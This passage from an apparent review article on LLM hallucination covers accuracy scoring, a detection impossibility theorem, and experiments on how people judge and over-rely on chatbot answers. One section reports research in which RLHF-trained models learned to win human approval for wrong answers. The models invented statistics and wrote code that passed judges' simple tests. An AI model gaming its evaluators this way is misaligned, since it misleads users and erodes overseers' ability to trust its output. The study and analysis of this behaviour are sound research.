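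Some tests have since begun to penalize errors. The net score on AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%, the point where guessing breaks even. That score stayed level between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 because, in effect, half of the newer model's extra answers were right. With a penalty of 3, its score would have fallen.

The right penalty depends on what an error costs. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator. It should probably also depend on who is asking, since an expert will catch some errors before they do any damage and a lay user mostly will not. At a threshold of 90%, where each error costs 9 points, Claude Fable 5.2 would have scored −29 on AA-Omniscience and Gemini 4 Carbon at least 24, although Fable 5.2 leads on the published net score.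 (Neither model was working to that penalty, so both might have answered differently.)

All this shows that accuracy scores reward guessing. It is weaker evidence that they are the main reason models guess, because the experiment changed prompts and scores but did not train any models. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), discussed with the tests of stated confidence, adds some support by training models to abstain. Developers also often train models on human ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If so, better leaderboards would remove only part of the pressure to guess.

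### When true examples are not enough

If models are going to keep guessing, software that detects their guesses would be useful. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) work out what such software would have to be given.

The formal setup starts from a finite or infinite list of possible worlds, each defined as the set of statements that are true in it. One world on the list, $K$, is the real one, and the detector has to work without being told which. The language model is also a set, $G$, of every statement it can output, and it hallucinates if $G$ contains anything outside $K$.

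The detector receives true statements from $K$ one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears. The detector can also check whether a given statement belongs to $G$ or to any world on the list. After each example, it outputs a verdict on whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds "in the limit" if all its verdicts are right from some point on, even if nothing signals that it has reached that point.

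Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible exactly when identification is possible. Identification means that some procedure could eventually settle on the right world, $K$, from the same examples. Detection follows easily from identification, because once a procedure has settled on $K$, it can go through all statements in order, looking for one that is in $G$ but not in $K$.

For the other direction, we run the detector on each world on the list as if that world were a model's output. We rule out any world that lacks one of the examples. The detector eventually flags as hallucinating any world that contains all of $K$ and something more. In the end, the first world on the list that passes both tests is $K$.

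Identification is usually impossible, as E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 with examples like the following. Let the statements be the whole numbers from 1 up. The true ones are either 1 to $n$, for some $n$, or all of them. The model outputs every number, so it hallucinates in every world except the last. Now let an opponent choose the examples:

| Examples shown | True statements if this went on forever | Verdict a working detector must reach |
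|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, ... | All numbers | No hallucination |
| (after stopping at 40) 40, 40, 40, ... | 1 to 40 | Hallucination |
| 41, 42, 43, ... | All numbers | No hallucination |
| (after stopping at 97) 97, 97, 97, ... | 1 to 97 | Hallucination |

The opponent moves to the next row as soon as the detector reaches the verdict in the current one. A working detector must eventually reach it, or it would fail in the world that row describes. So the verdict flips back and forth forever. The whole sequence includes every number, so the right verdict is "no hallucination", but the detector never settles on it.

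Dana Angluin found the general condition in 1980. Every world on the list must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements that no smaller world inside it contains in full. The world of all numbers has none, because any finite set of numbers with largest member $n$ also fits into the world that stops at $n$. If we knew in advance that the true numbers stop somewhere, the detector could take the largest number seen so far as the limit, and it would eventually be right.

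Giving the detector false statements labeled as false also solves the problem. The detector only has to check whether the model can output any of them. Suppose the true numbers are 1 to 40 and the detector now sees every number with a correct label. Eventually it sees 41 labeled false. The model outputs 41, so it hallucinates, and no later example can change that. If all numbers are true, the detector never sees a false label and is right to keep answering "no hallucination", though it can never be certain. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this method works for every list of worlds.

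A guarantee "in the limit" puts no bound on the number of labels needed, so the decisive one could come after a billion others. But *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) shows that when examples are drawn at random and include both true and false ones, the chance of picking the wrong world falls exponentially with the number of examples.

The theorem's setting differs greatly from a user's. It has no prompts, and because $G$ is a set without probabilities, a model that produces one falsehood in a trillion statements counts the same as one that is wrong every time. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a detector could tell when the share of falsehoods exceeds some limit. The theorem also does not rule out detectors that are useful but imperfect. The detector in the earlier worked example would count as a failure by the theorem's standard.

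The verdict is also about the whole model, and for current chatbots everybody already knows it. A user wants to know whether one particular answer is false, and the impossibility result does not hold for a single answer. A detector could label the answer false until it appears among the true examples. A true answer eventually appears there and a false one never does, so the label ends up correct in either case. But this detector also flags every true answer that has not yet appeared, so in practice it is little use without a very complete reference work.

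### Who can supply the labels

Karbasi and colleagues describe the labels as coming from experts, although the proof only requires them to be correct. A lay user can't supply correct labels for their own question. A tenant who could label "the notice period is 30 days" as false would already know the notice period and wouldn't need a detector.

A housing lawyer could label a few thousand answers about leases in advance, and a developer could train a detector on them. But in the theorem, the detector eventually receives a label for every statement, including the one the tenant is asking about. A real detector has labels for only a tiny fraction of statements, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will extrapolate correctly to the rest. Some questions need no expert, because a failed repair or a proof-checking program can show that an answer is wrong.

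A wrong label can mislead a detector permanently. If all numbers are true and somebody labels 41 as false by mistake, the detector in the proof will always report that the model hallucinates. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection is possible when some labels are wrong. Such mistakes are a practical concern because the raters who favor confident answers also supply labels. A rater who does not know the notice period may well mark a fluent "30 days" as better than "I'm not sure". A second model could do the labeling instead, but it may share the first one's errors. The tests of second models address how much one can learn about those errors without ground truth.

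## Experiments that ask people to tell right answers from wrong ones

The most direct way to find out whether people can spot hallucinations is to show them right and wrong answers and ask which are which. Because the researchers know which answers are right, they can count how many wrong answers people accept and how many right ones they reject. They can also test the old claim that judging an answer takes the same knowledge as giving one, by comparing people who know the subject with people who don't.

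### Students judging answers in their own subject

Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein ran such an experiment at the University of Göttingen ten weeks after ChatGPT came out and reported it in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023). They analyzed the ratings of 97 students, most of them in their first semester of physics. Each student saw three mechanics questions and estimated, without working out the answer, how many of six exam points they would get. They then rated four answers to each question, all labeled as ChatGPT's. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, had written three of them, all wrong, incomplete or misleading. The researchers had written the fourth, which was correct.

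Most students had seen the first question, about two cylinders rolling down a slope, as homework a few weeks earlier. Students rated the correct answer 4.0 out of 5 for scientific accuracy and the three ChatGPT answers about 2.1 on average. The ratings for language were much closer, at 4.1 and about 3.6. Students who expected more exam points saw a larger difference in accuracy between the correct answer and the others. The same relationship appeared, with weaker evidence, for a harder question about waves, but not for the hardest question.

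That question is about scraps of paper in a glass of water. After somebody stirs the water, "the paper scraps rise and collect in the middle of the bottom", and the students had to judge explanations of why. In the correct explanation, the rotation drives the water outward, but friction slows the water near the bottom. This creates a second current that runs inward along the bottom, up the middle and back down at the edge, carrying the scraps to the center.

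Two of ChatGPT's explanations included claims that a student could doubt from everyday experience, for example that paper becomes less dense as it soaks up water. The remaining explanation nearly passed as correct. It attributed the effect to buoyancy and a current that lifts the scraps, which then sink and settle in the middle because of "the natural balancing of the currents". That phrase only restates what needs explaining, but it is hard to contradict. Dahlkemper and colleagues suggest that the answer did well because it contained no wrong statements and seemed to address the question. They write in their abstract that students rated it as good as the correct answer, but in the detailed results the correct answer was rated significantly higher for accuracy, though not for language.

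A reader can reject a false statement with a little relevant knowledge, but to notice that an explanation leaves out the main cause, they need some idea of what that cause is. Few of the students had such an idea, which may also be why their estimated exam points made no difference on this question. A student who expected four points may just have been more optimistic than one who expected two.

Students can do much better on material they have studied. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students at Duke University four multiple-choice physics questions, each with an answer and a short justification from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Two of the answers were wrong, and the model tended to repeat both errors when asked again. All the students had taken or were taking mechanics, electricity and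 magnetism, or both.

The students accepted a wrong solution in 6 of 76 judgments (7.9%) and rejected a right one in 16 of 76 (21.1%). By Deutsch and Oca's own counts, the students caught 92% of the errors, and their more common mistake was rejecting a correct solution. Deutsch and Oca nevertheless conclude that engineering students do not reliably detect hallucinations, and one sentence in their results reverses the comparison.

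However, four questions are far too few to give a general rate. One correct solution accounts for 12 of the 16 wrongful rejections, so replacing that question could have changed the result considerably. The questions also came from standard tests of basic concepts, so a student who had learned the material, unlike a lay user, could work out the answer and compare it with the model's.

Deutsch and Oca also report that the more often students used AI, the fewer solutions they judged correctly. This correlation doesn't show that heavy users accepted more hallucinations, because the score counts both accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of right answers.

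### Experts and laypeople judging the same answers

Everyone in the two student experiments had some training in the subject. In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) compared 30 people who had a degree in health or medicine with 30 who had no medical background. The researchers took health questions and correct answers from three existing collections and asked GPT-3.5 to write wrong answers that sounded plausible. One of these gave long exposure to cold as the main cause of pneumonia. About 74% of the answers GPT-3.5 wrote contained an error. Three experts and three laypeople judged each answer in a sample of 500.

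The headline measure is the macro-F1, which combines how well a judge handles the wrong answers with how well they handle the right ones. Experts scored 0.70 and laypeople 0.57, and someone tossing a coin would score about 0.47. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 0.56 on the same task. (The tests of second models cover how newer ones do as judges.)

The published results also allow a comparison on the scale of the AUROC. For someone who only answers yes or no, the AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers they catch and the share of right answers they accept:

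| Source of the questions | Experts | Laypeople | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on a health website | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Questions people sent to a medical library | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Questions about medication | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Experts did better on all three sets, but scores differed more between sets than between groups. Laypeople did better on short, tidy questions than experts did on questions that people had sent to the US National Library of Medicine. Those questions were longer, averaging 42 words, and often asked about the writer's own circumstances. In one, an airport worker asks when they can return to work without exposing people to shingles. These questions are probably the closest to what people type into a chatbot, and laypeople were barely better than chance on them. On the same scale, the Duke students would score 0.86.

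The expert figures need some caution. Agarwal and colleagues also used experts, apparently the same 30, to confirm that the answers were right or wrong as intended, and report agreement of 0.83 after correcting for chance. That would mean the experts matched roughly nine labels in ten. Yet as judges they were right only 81%, 59% and 73% of the time on the three sets, which is hard to reconcile with the agreement figure if both describe the same judgments.

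Some of the errors could also be caught without medical knowledge. About a third of the wrong answers contradicted themselves, which a careful layperson could notice, and another third strayed from the question. For example, when someone asked what harm peroxide ear drops would do to a broken eardrum, one reply was "Be very careful. Hydrogen peroxide can damage you." Only the remaining third contradicted established facts. The comparison between experts and laypeople therefore mixes easier and harder cases, and the gap might be wider for false facts alone.

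The experts drew on memory but told the researchers that they had also looked things up on sites such as UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians, and the website of Britain's National Health Service. Part of their advantage may come from knowing where to look and how to read what they found.

Web search alone does not replace knowledge of the subject, at least on very hard questions. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had a doctorate in the relevant field, or were studying for one, got about 65% right. People with similar training in a different field got 34%, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

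GPQA's non-experts had to recognize the right answer among plausible wrong ones, a problem similar to judging a chatbot's answers. The result is an extreme case because the question writers tried to make the questions hard to look up, so a tenant checking a notice period would have a better chance of finding the right answer. Still, it shows that intelligent, motivated people with plenty of time and a search engine can do little better than guess on questions outside their own field.

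Experts also miss errors in their own field, particularly small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI system that rates teaching videos, the researchers planted wrong ratings among the system's output. Experts caught 29% of those that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. Most experts kept their own ratings whether or not they noticed the error, changing them in 21% of cases when the AI's rating was wrong and 17% when it was right.

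People who know a subject may also not know how chatbots go wrong in it. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) had researchers test a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. They wrote probing questions, and one researcher checked whether the system had drawn on the right part of the paper. But most never checked whether its citations were accurate. The study suggests they were short of time and did not know that invented citations are a common fault.

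### Why fluent answers seem true

The Göttingen students' ratings of language and accuracy were positively correlated, at between 0.45 and 0.60. On the waves question, differences between the answers explained 49% of the variation in the accuracy ratings, but only 26% after Dahlkemper and colleagues adjusted for the language ratings. They take this as a sign that good writing can mask bad physics. The influence could also run the other way, because one of the two language ratings was for comprehensibility, and a student who believes an explanation may well find it easier to understand.

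Psychologists have better evidence from experiments that vary how easy a statement is to process without changing its content. People tend to judge statements that are easier to process as more likely to be true (the fluency effect). Experimenters usually make a statement easier to process by showing it twice. Believing repeated statements makes some sense as a rule of thumb, since true statements are probably repeated more often than any particular false one.

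In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues tested whether the effect persists when people know the facts. They showed students statements that included falsehoods such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". Later the students rated the truth of these statements and new ones, and in one experiment they also took a test of whether they knew the facts. Repetition made false statements seem truer even to students who knew the correct answer. Fazio and colleagues call this knowledge neglect. They suggest that when a statement feels familiar, people may accept it without searching their memory for a reason to reject it. If they are right, the pharmacist from the earlier example could know the limit for paracetamol and still miss a wrong one in a smoothly written paragraph.

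That is an extrapolation, because reading a well-written answer once is different from seeing the same sentence twice. The shifts in the repetition experiments are also modest, and repetition rarely makes people firmly believe a statement they know to be false. A 2026 study at Radboud University, *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination*, is more directly relevant. Readers who had passed a quiz on *The Lord of the Rings* reportedly missed most of the errors in a fluent chat about it.

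Knowledge seems to help more when people are looking for errors. In 2020 Nadia Brashier and colleagues asked some participants to rate the truth of statements when they first saw them. This kept repetition from later making the statements seem truer, but only when participants had the relevant knowledge. On this evidence, telling lay users to concentrate on accuracy would do little by itself.

A chatbot's manner can have a similar influence. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that people agreed with a chatbot's wrong answers more often when its tone was warm. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar at Penn State found that people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (reported in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

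### Training on approval makes errors harder to spot

If fluent and confident answers win people over, training a model on people's approval could make its errors more convincing. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second program learns to predict people's ratings, and developers then adjust the model to score well with it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects how well people can judge the model's answers.

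They trained small models, with about seven billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other was to write short programs. For the passages, Wen and colleagues used two different predictors of human ratings, one built from judgments of this very task and one from general chatbot ratings. For programming they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, after noticing that human judges tended to check programs with a few simple tests of their own. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged the models' answers before and after the training:

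| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | All judgments that were mistaken, before | All judgments that were mistaken, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

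The models barely became more accurate, but people approved of their output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points. Each passage question had only two options, so the readers with an error rate of 58.5% would have done better to ignore the model's argument and guess.

The comments and programs suggest how this happened. Before training, the model's case for a wrong answer was often irrelevant or inconsistent. In one example, it began by defending option A and ended by defending B. After training, the model argued consistently and supported its choice with quotations or statistics, some of them made up. One judge cited invented figures as a reason for agreeing. The programs became harder to read, with fewer self-contained parts, so judges had to rely on tests. Wrong programs could pass every test a judge wrote.

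Readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so people did not try less hard. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the answers were correct, and those models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause, rather than training itself.

The study does not establish how large the effect is in current chatbots. The models were small even by 2024 standards, and the programming reward closely resembled the checks that judges would later use. Wen and colleagues did not vary the judges' skill, but the readers, like lay users, had to rely largely on how convincing the argument was. They had the source passages in front of them, but these averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which is too long to read properly in three minutes.

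Training a model on human approval can make bad answers harder for a lay user to spot, because it rewards answers with fewer inconsistencies and odd arguments, whether or not they are more accurate.

### What changes when people are told to judge

All these experiments supply something that everyday users often lack, which is a reason to be suspicious. A student whom a researcher asks "is this solution correct?" has already taken the step from reading to doubting. The experiments therefore measure how well people judge once they are skeptical, and say little about how often they become skeptical on their own. Yazan and colleagues found that some users always checked a chatbot's answers and others never did, even with fact-checking tools at hand. Someone in the second group might do very well at Duke's task and still catch nothing at home. (Later experiments test whether warnings can make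 such people more careful.)

Errors were also far more common in these experiments than in most everyday use. Three quarters of the answers were wrong in the Göttingen experiment and in *MEDHALU*, and half were wrong at Duke. Even in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which asked people to check facts that an AI system had extracted from science news, the researchers made 30% of the answers wrong. By comparison, about 13% of Claude Fable 5.2's answers to the deliberately difficult questions of AA-Omniscience are wrong.

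How often a person is right to doubt an answer depends on how common wrong answers are, as it does with a detector's flags. At Duke, 70 of the 86 solutions that students rejected were wrong, or 81%. If only 5% of all the solutions had been wrong, and the students had caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates, 19% of the rejected solutions would have been wrong.

The participants' rates of missed errors and false alarms would probably have been different if errors had been rarer. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target, as airport screeners search bags. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. If reading chatbot answers works the same way, people who seldom meet an error will miss a larger share of errors than these experiments suggest, but raise fewer false alarms.

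The measures of knowledge are also often rough. The Göttingen students estimated their own exam points, and a medical degree does not guarantee knowledge of peroxide ear drops. Testing people on each fact, as Fazio and colleagues did, would show whether they miss errors because they don't know the facts or because they don't use what they know. The two problems need different remedies, since a reminder to think about accuracy can only help people who know the facts.

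Confidence is a poor substitute for testing whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. The chatbot was more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer only among people who had been very confident in their first answer. But in a trial run of the same questions, undergraduates got 47% right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, while their confidence averaged 64%.

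Practice did not make up for this unless people learned the right answers. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants came to follow a consistently right chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the right chatbot 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, but the difference was not reliable. A tenant who never learns what the law says gets no such feedback, however many questions they have asked before.

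## Experiments in which people use AI answers to get a task done

People mostly use chatbots for a practical purpose, such as choosing a car, planning a trip or finding out whether a headache is serious. Some experiments reproduce this situation by giving participants a task and an AI system that gets some answers wrong. In judging experiments, researchers ask participants whether an answer is right, but here nobody tells them to look for errors, so the results depend on whether they become suspicious at all.

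People may seldom wonder whether an AI's answer is true. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which people in cooperative conversation rarely wondered whether the other person was telling the truth unless something prompted them, though they leave open how far this applies to AI advisors. Most experiments record only the final decision, so researchers usually have to infer from it whether people were suspicious.

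### Choosing a car

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues had 90 Americans choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space with the rear seats folded down, relative to its length. Some participants used a search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences. The paper is an early version of work published in 2025.

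On four ordinary pairs of cars, people using a search engine and people using an AI tool both chose correctly more than 90% of the time, and the AI group took about half as long. On the fifth pair, the AI tool tended to give one car's cargo space with the seats up, which made the roomier car look like the smaller one. On that pair, 93% of the search engine group chose correctly, compared with 47% of the AI group. Nobody who received the wrong figure asked about it again, although it was oddly small for a large SUV. The two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

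A second experiment, with an older model, shows how little the error itself prompted people to check. Nineteen participants who saw plain answers asked for a full comparison on two pairs in a row. The tool gave all 19 the right answer the first time and a wrong one the second time. Two of them asked a meaningful follow-up question after the right answer, and two did so after the wrong one. The numbers are tiny, and participants received a flat fee, so choosing the wrong car cost them nothing. (The experiment's main purpose was to test colored highlighting of doubtful figures, which belongs with the other interface remedies.)

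### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A person who doesn't know something can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how access to AI advice affects this choice. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants typed their answers and could always say they didn't know.

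The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would usually invent something. Asked which pet a character has in *Joseph: King of Dreams*, it suggested a monkey, a falcon and a dove at different times, but the right answer is a cat. Anyone who saw all three suggestions would have known something was wrong, but in the experiments that used these stored answers, each participant saw at most one.

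In the first experiment, participants who could send each question to the model declined to answer 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for those who couldn't. The live model failed to reply to about a tenth of the requests, so the second experiment used stored answers. In that experiment, participants responded "I don't know" 44% of the time without the AI answers and 3% of the time with them.

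The third experiment also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without AI advice and 75.9 with it, while correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The confidence ratings make it less likely that people were just copying the advice to finish an online survey quickly.

The drop in correct answers is more worrying than the drop in "I don't know". If the AI had only given answers to people who would otherwise have said "I don't know", the share of correct answers would have stayed at 28% or risen slightly. It fell by almost two thirds, so some people who would have been right without the AI must have given its wrong answer instead.

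In the last three experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid about half the participants for accuracy. A right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and "I don't know" changed nothing, so answering made sense only for someone more than 50% sure. In the fourth and fifth experiments, the researchers repeated this rule with every question and dropped the confidence ratings, which they suspected of encouraging people to guess.

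| Experiment | AI advice | "I don't know", unpaid | "I don't know", paid | Correct, unpaid | Correct, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | None | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Third | On request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Fourth | None | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| Fourth | On request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Fifth | None | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| Fifth | Shown automatically | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

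Payment made people ask the AI slightly less often. In the fourth experiment, it lowered the average from 5.3 of the six questions to 4.5. People also got more answers right when they were paid, but the rate of "I don't know" answers never rose above 8% when AI advice was available. Based on the averages from the fourth experiment, a paid participant would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with access to the AI and about 3 cents without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of payment on how often people answered "I don't know", but they found no reliable sign of this in any of the three experiments.

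In the fifth experiment, participants saw the advice beside each question without asking for it, as people see AI summaries in search results. The effect was as large as before. This rules out one explanation of the earlier results, that people who choose to consult an AI have already decided to give an answer.

These experiments don't show how often people get bad advice, because the researchers deliberately used a weak model. In July 2026 they put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed the question about the car a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they answered most of the others correctly. By the researchers' key, two of the 18 stored answers from Step 3.5 Flash would count as correct (a green turtle and a white uniform). Someone who copied every suggestion would therefore have scored about 11% on average, and unpaid participants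 with AI advice scored between 7% and 11%.

### Following right advice and wrong advice

The film advice was nearly always wrong, so those experiments can't show whether people treat right and wrong advice differently. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested this by varying the AI's accuracy. The 1,372 participants were given seven puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The obvious answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

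In the first of three experiments, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. After consulting it, they gave its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. They therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71% of the puzzles on which it was set to give correct advice and 32% of those on which it was set to give wrong advice. Their average confidence was also higher, at 77% compared with 65%, and it did not reliably fall when the chatbot was wrong on more of their puzzles.

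Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. However, they infer the lack of scrutiny from people's answers, and the wrong advice was always the answer people tend to give anyway. Someone who already thinks "10 cents" before the chatbot gives the same answer has not given up a better one. The fall from 46% to 32% is therefore a better measure of the harm than the 80% who followed wrong advice.

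The result is still striking because these puzzles need no special knowledge. Simple arithmetic is enough to see that if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Many participants could have caught the error but didn't, so lack of knowledge cannot fully explain why people follow wrong answers.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had solved it. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often, 92% compared with 88%. Overall, they were better at telling right advice from wrong, with an AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.54.

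Participants received payment and feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Feedback probably contributed, because Jones and colleagues found that people who saw the right answers learned to follow a reliable chatbot and ignore an unreliable one. Even with both payment and feedback, participants solved only 46% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64% of the puzzles they had to do without it.

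### What gets lost between a model and its user

The film and puzzle experiments gave people one clear answer to a question that the researchers had written. When people ask about their health, they also have to decide what to tell the chatbot, which often suggests several possibilities. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this with 1,298 adults in the UK and ten medical scenarios in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). In one scenario, a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Doctors had worked out the correct answers in advance.

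Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better than the chatbot users, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

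The 60-point gap in naming conditions arose in two stages. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, which accounts for about 26 points. At least 34 more points came from users leaving relevant conditions out of their final answers even though the chatbot had mentioned them.

Part of the first loss came from users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o recommended emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. GPT-4o's answer was also at fault, since a stiff neck with a severe headache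 is already a warning sign. But a person without medical training may not realize that they should mention how suddenly a headache began.

The second loss clearly shows the lay user's problem, because the chatbot had suggested the right answer and people still could not pick it out. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they did little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Being more skeptical of every suggestion would not have helped them, because they were already leaving out too many correct ones.

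Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models may prompt users for missing symptoms and suggest fewer irrelevant conditions, but only a test with real users can show how much that helps. Simulated users are a poor substitute. When Bean and colleagues used a language model to play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real people did, and its results for each scenario did not predict real people's results.

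### When deferring is reasonable

Following a tool that is usually right can be sensible even if it sometimes leads to a mistake. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy. The SUV shoppers had a similar reason to follow their tool, which had saved them time on four pairs and generally served them well.

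Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their experiments exclude this explanation because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and may have assumed that the unnamed AI was as good as the ones they used at home. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of the six film questions right by the researchers' answer key, so a confidence of 76 would have been about right for either of them. The experiments show that people's trust was misplaced in this case, but not that it was unreasonable given what they knew.

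Whether it is worth checking an answer depends on what is at stake. Let $e$ be the chance that the answer is wrong, $d$ the chance that a check would reveal the error, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong answer and $c$ the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

$$e \cdot d \cdot L > c$$

Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that the landlord may keep the deposit. The tenant thinks there is a 5% chance that this is wrong, and checking would take half an hour, which the tenant values at $10. If the check would catch half of such errors, it is worth doing for any deposit above $400. If the tenant understands so little law that the check would catch only one error in ten, the deposit would have to exceed $2,000. So the less able people are to judge an answer, the more reasonable it is for them to accept it unchecked. Lay users may therefore check less than experts without being lazier or more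 gullible, and making checks easier could help them more than urging them to be careful.

People have less reason to defer to an AI when they already have evidence against its answer. The SUV shoppers could see that the cargo space was small, and the film participants who would have been right on their own presumably had some memory to weigh against the AI's suggestion. Payment also led people with AI advice to give more right answers, which suggests that they had knowledge they weren't using. But someone who ignores such evidence when nothing is at stake may just be saving effort.

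An experiment that records only the final answer can't tell a person who defers for good reason from one who fails to notice an error, because both give the same answer. Several changes in design would help:

- Mixing right and wrong advice, as Shaw and Nave did, is informative if the wrong advice contains a clue that participants are able to spot. Without a clue, even a perfectly rational person would follow both equally often.
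- Asking for people's own answers before they see the AI's would show who gives up a right answer for a wrong one.
- Researchers could tell participants how reliable the AI is, and vary the figure. Someone who defers rationally and cannot check should be about as confident as the AI is reliable. In Shaw and Nave's experiment with feedback, the chatbot was right about half the time, but average confidence on puzzles where it was available was 82%, with no reliable difference between right and wrong advice.

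Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to rank survival items, summarize an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers. People whose work contained fewer of these errors tended to read the task carefully first and edit what they pasted. Those who adopted more errors often skipped the initial reading, copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot's answers.

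Some of the people who relied too heavily on the chatbot asked it follow-up questions about a wrong answer and then accepted the answer anyway. A final score would not distinguish them from people who noticed nothing wrong, although they had been suspicious and needed a better way to check. These patterns are only correlations, and the setting encouraged reliance, because the researchers told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made it hard to manage without it.

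## Tests of detectors that ask the model the same question repeatedly

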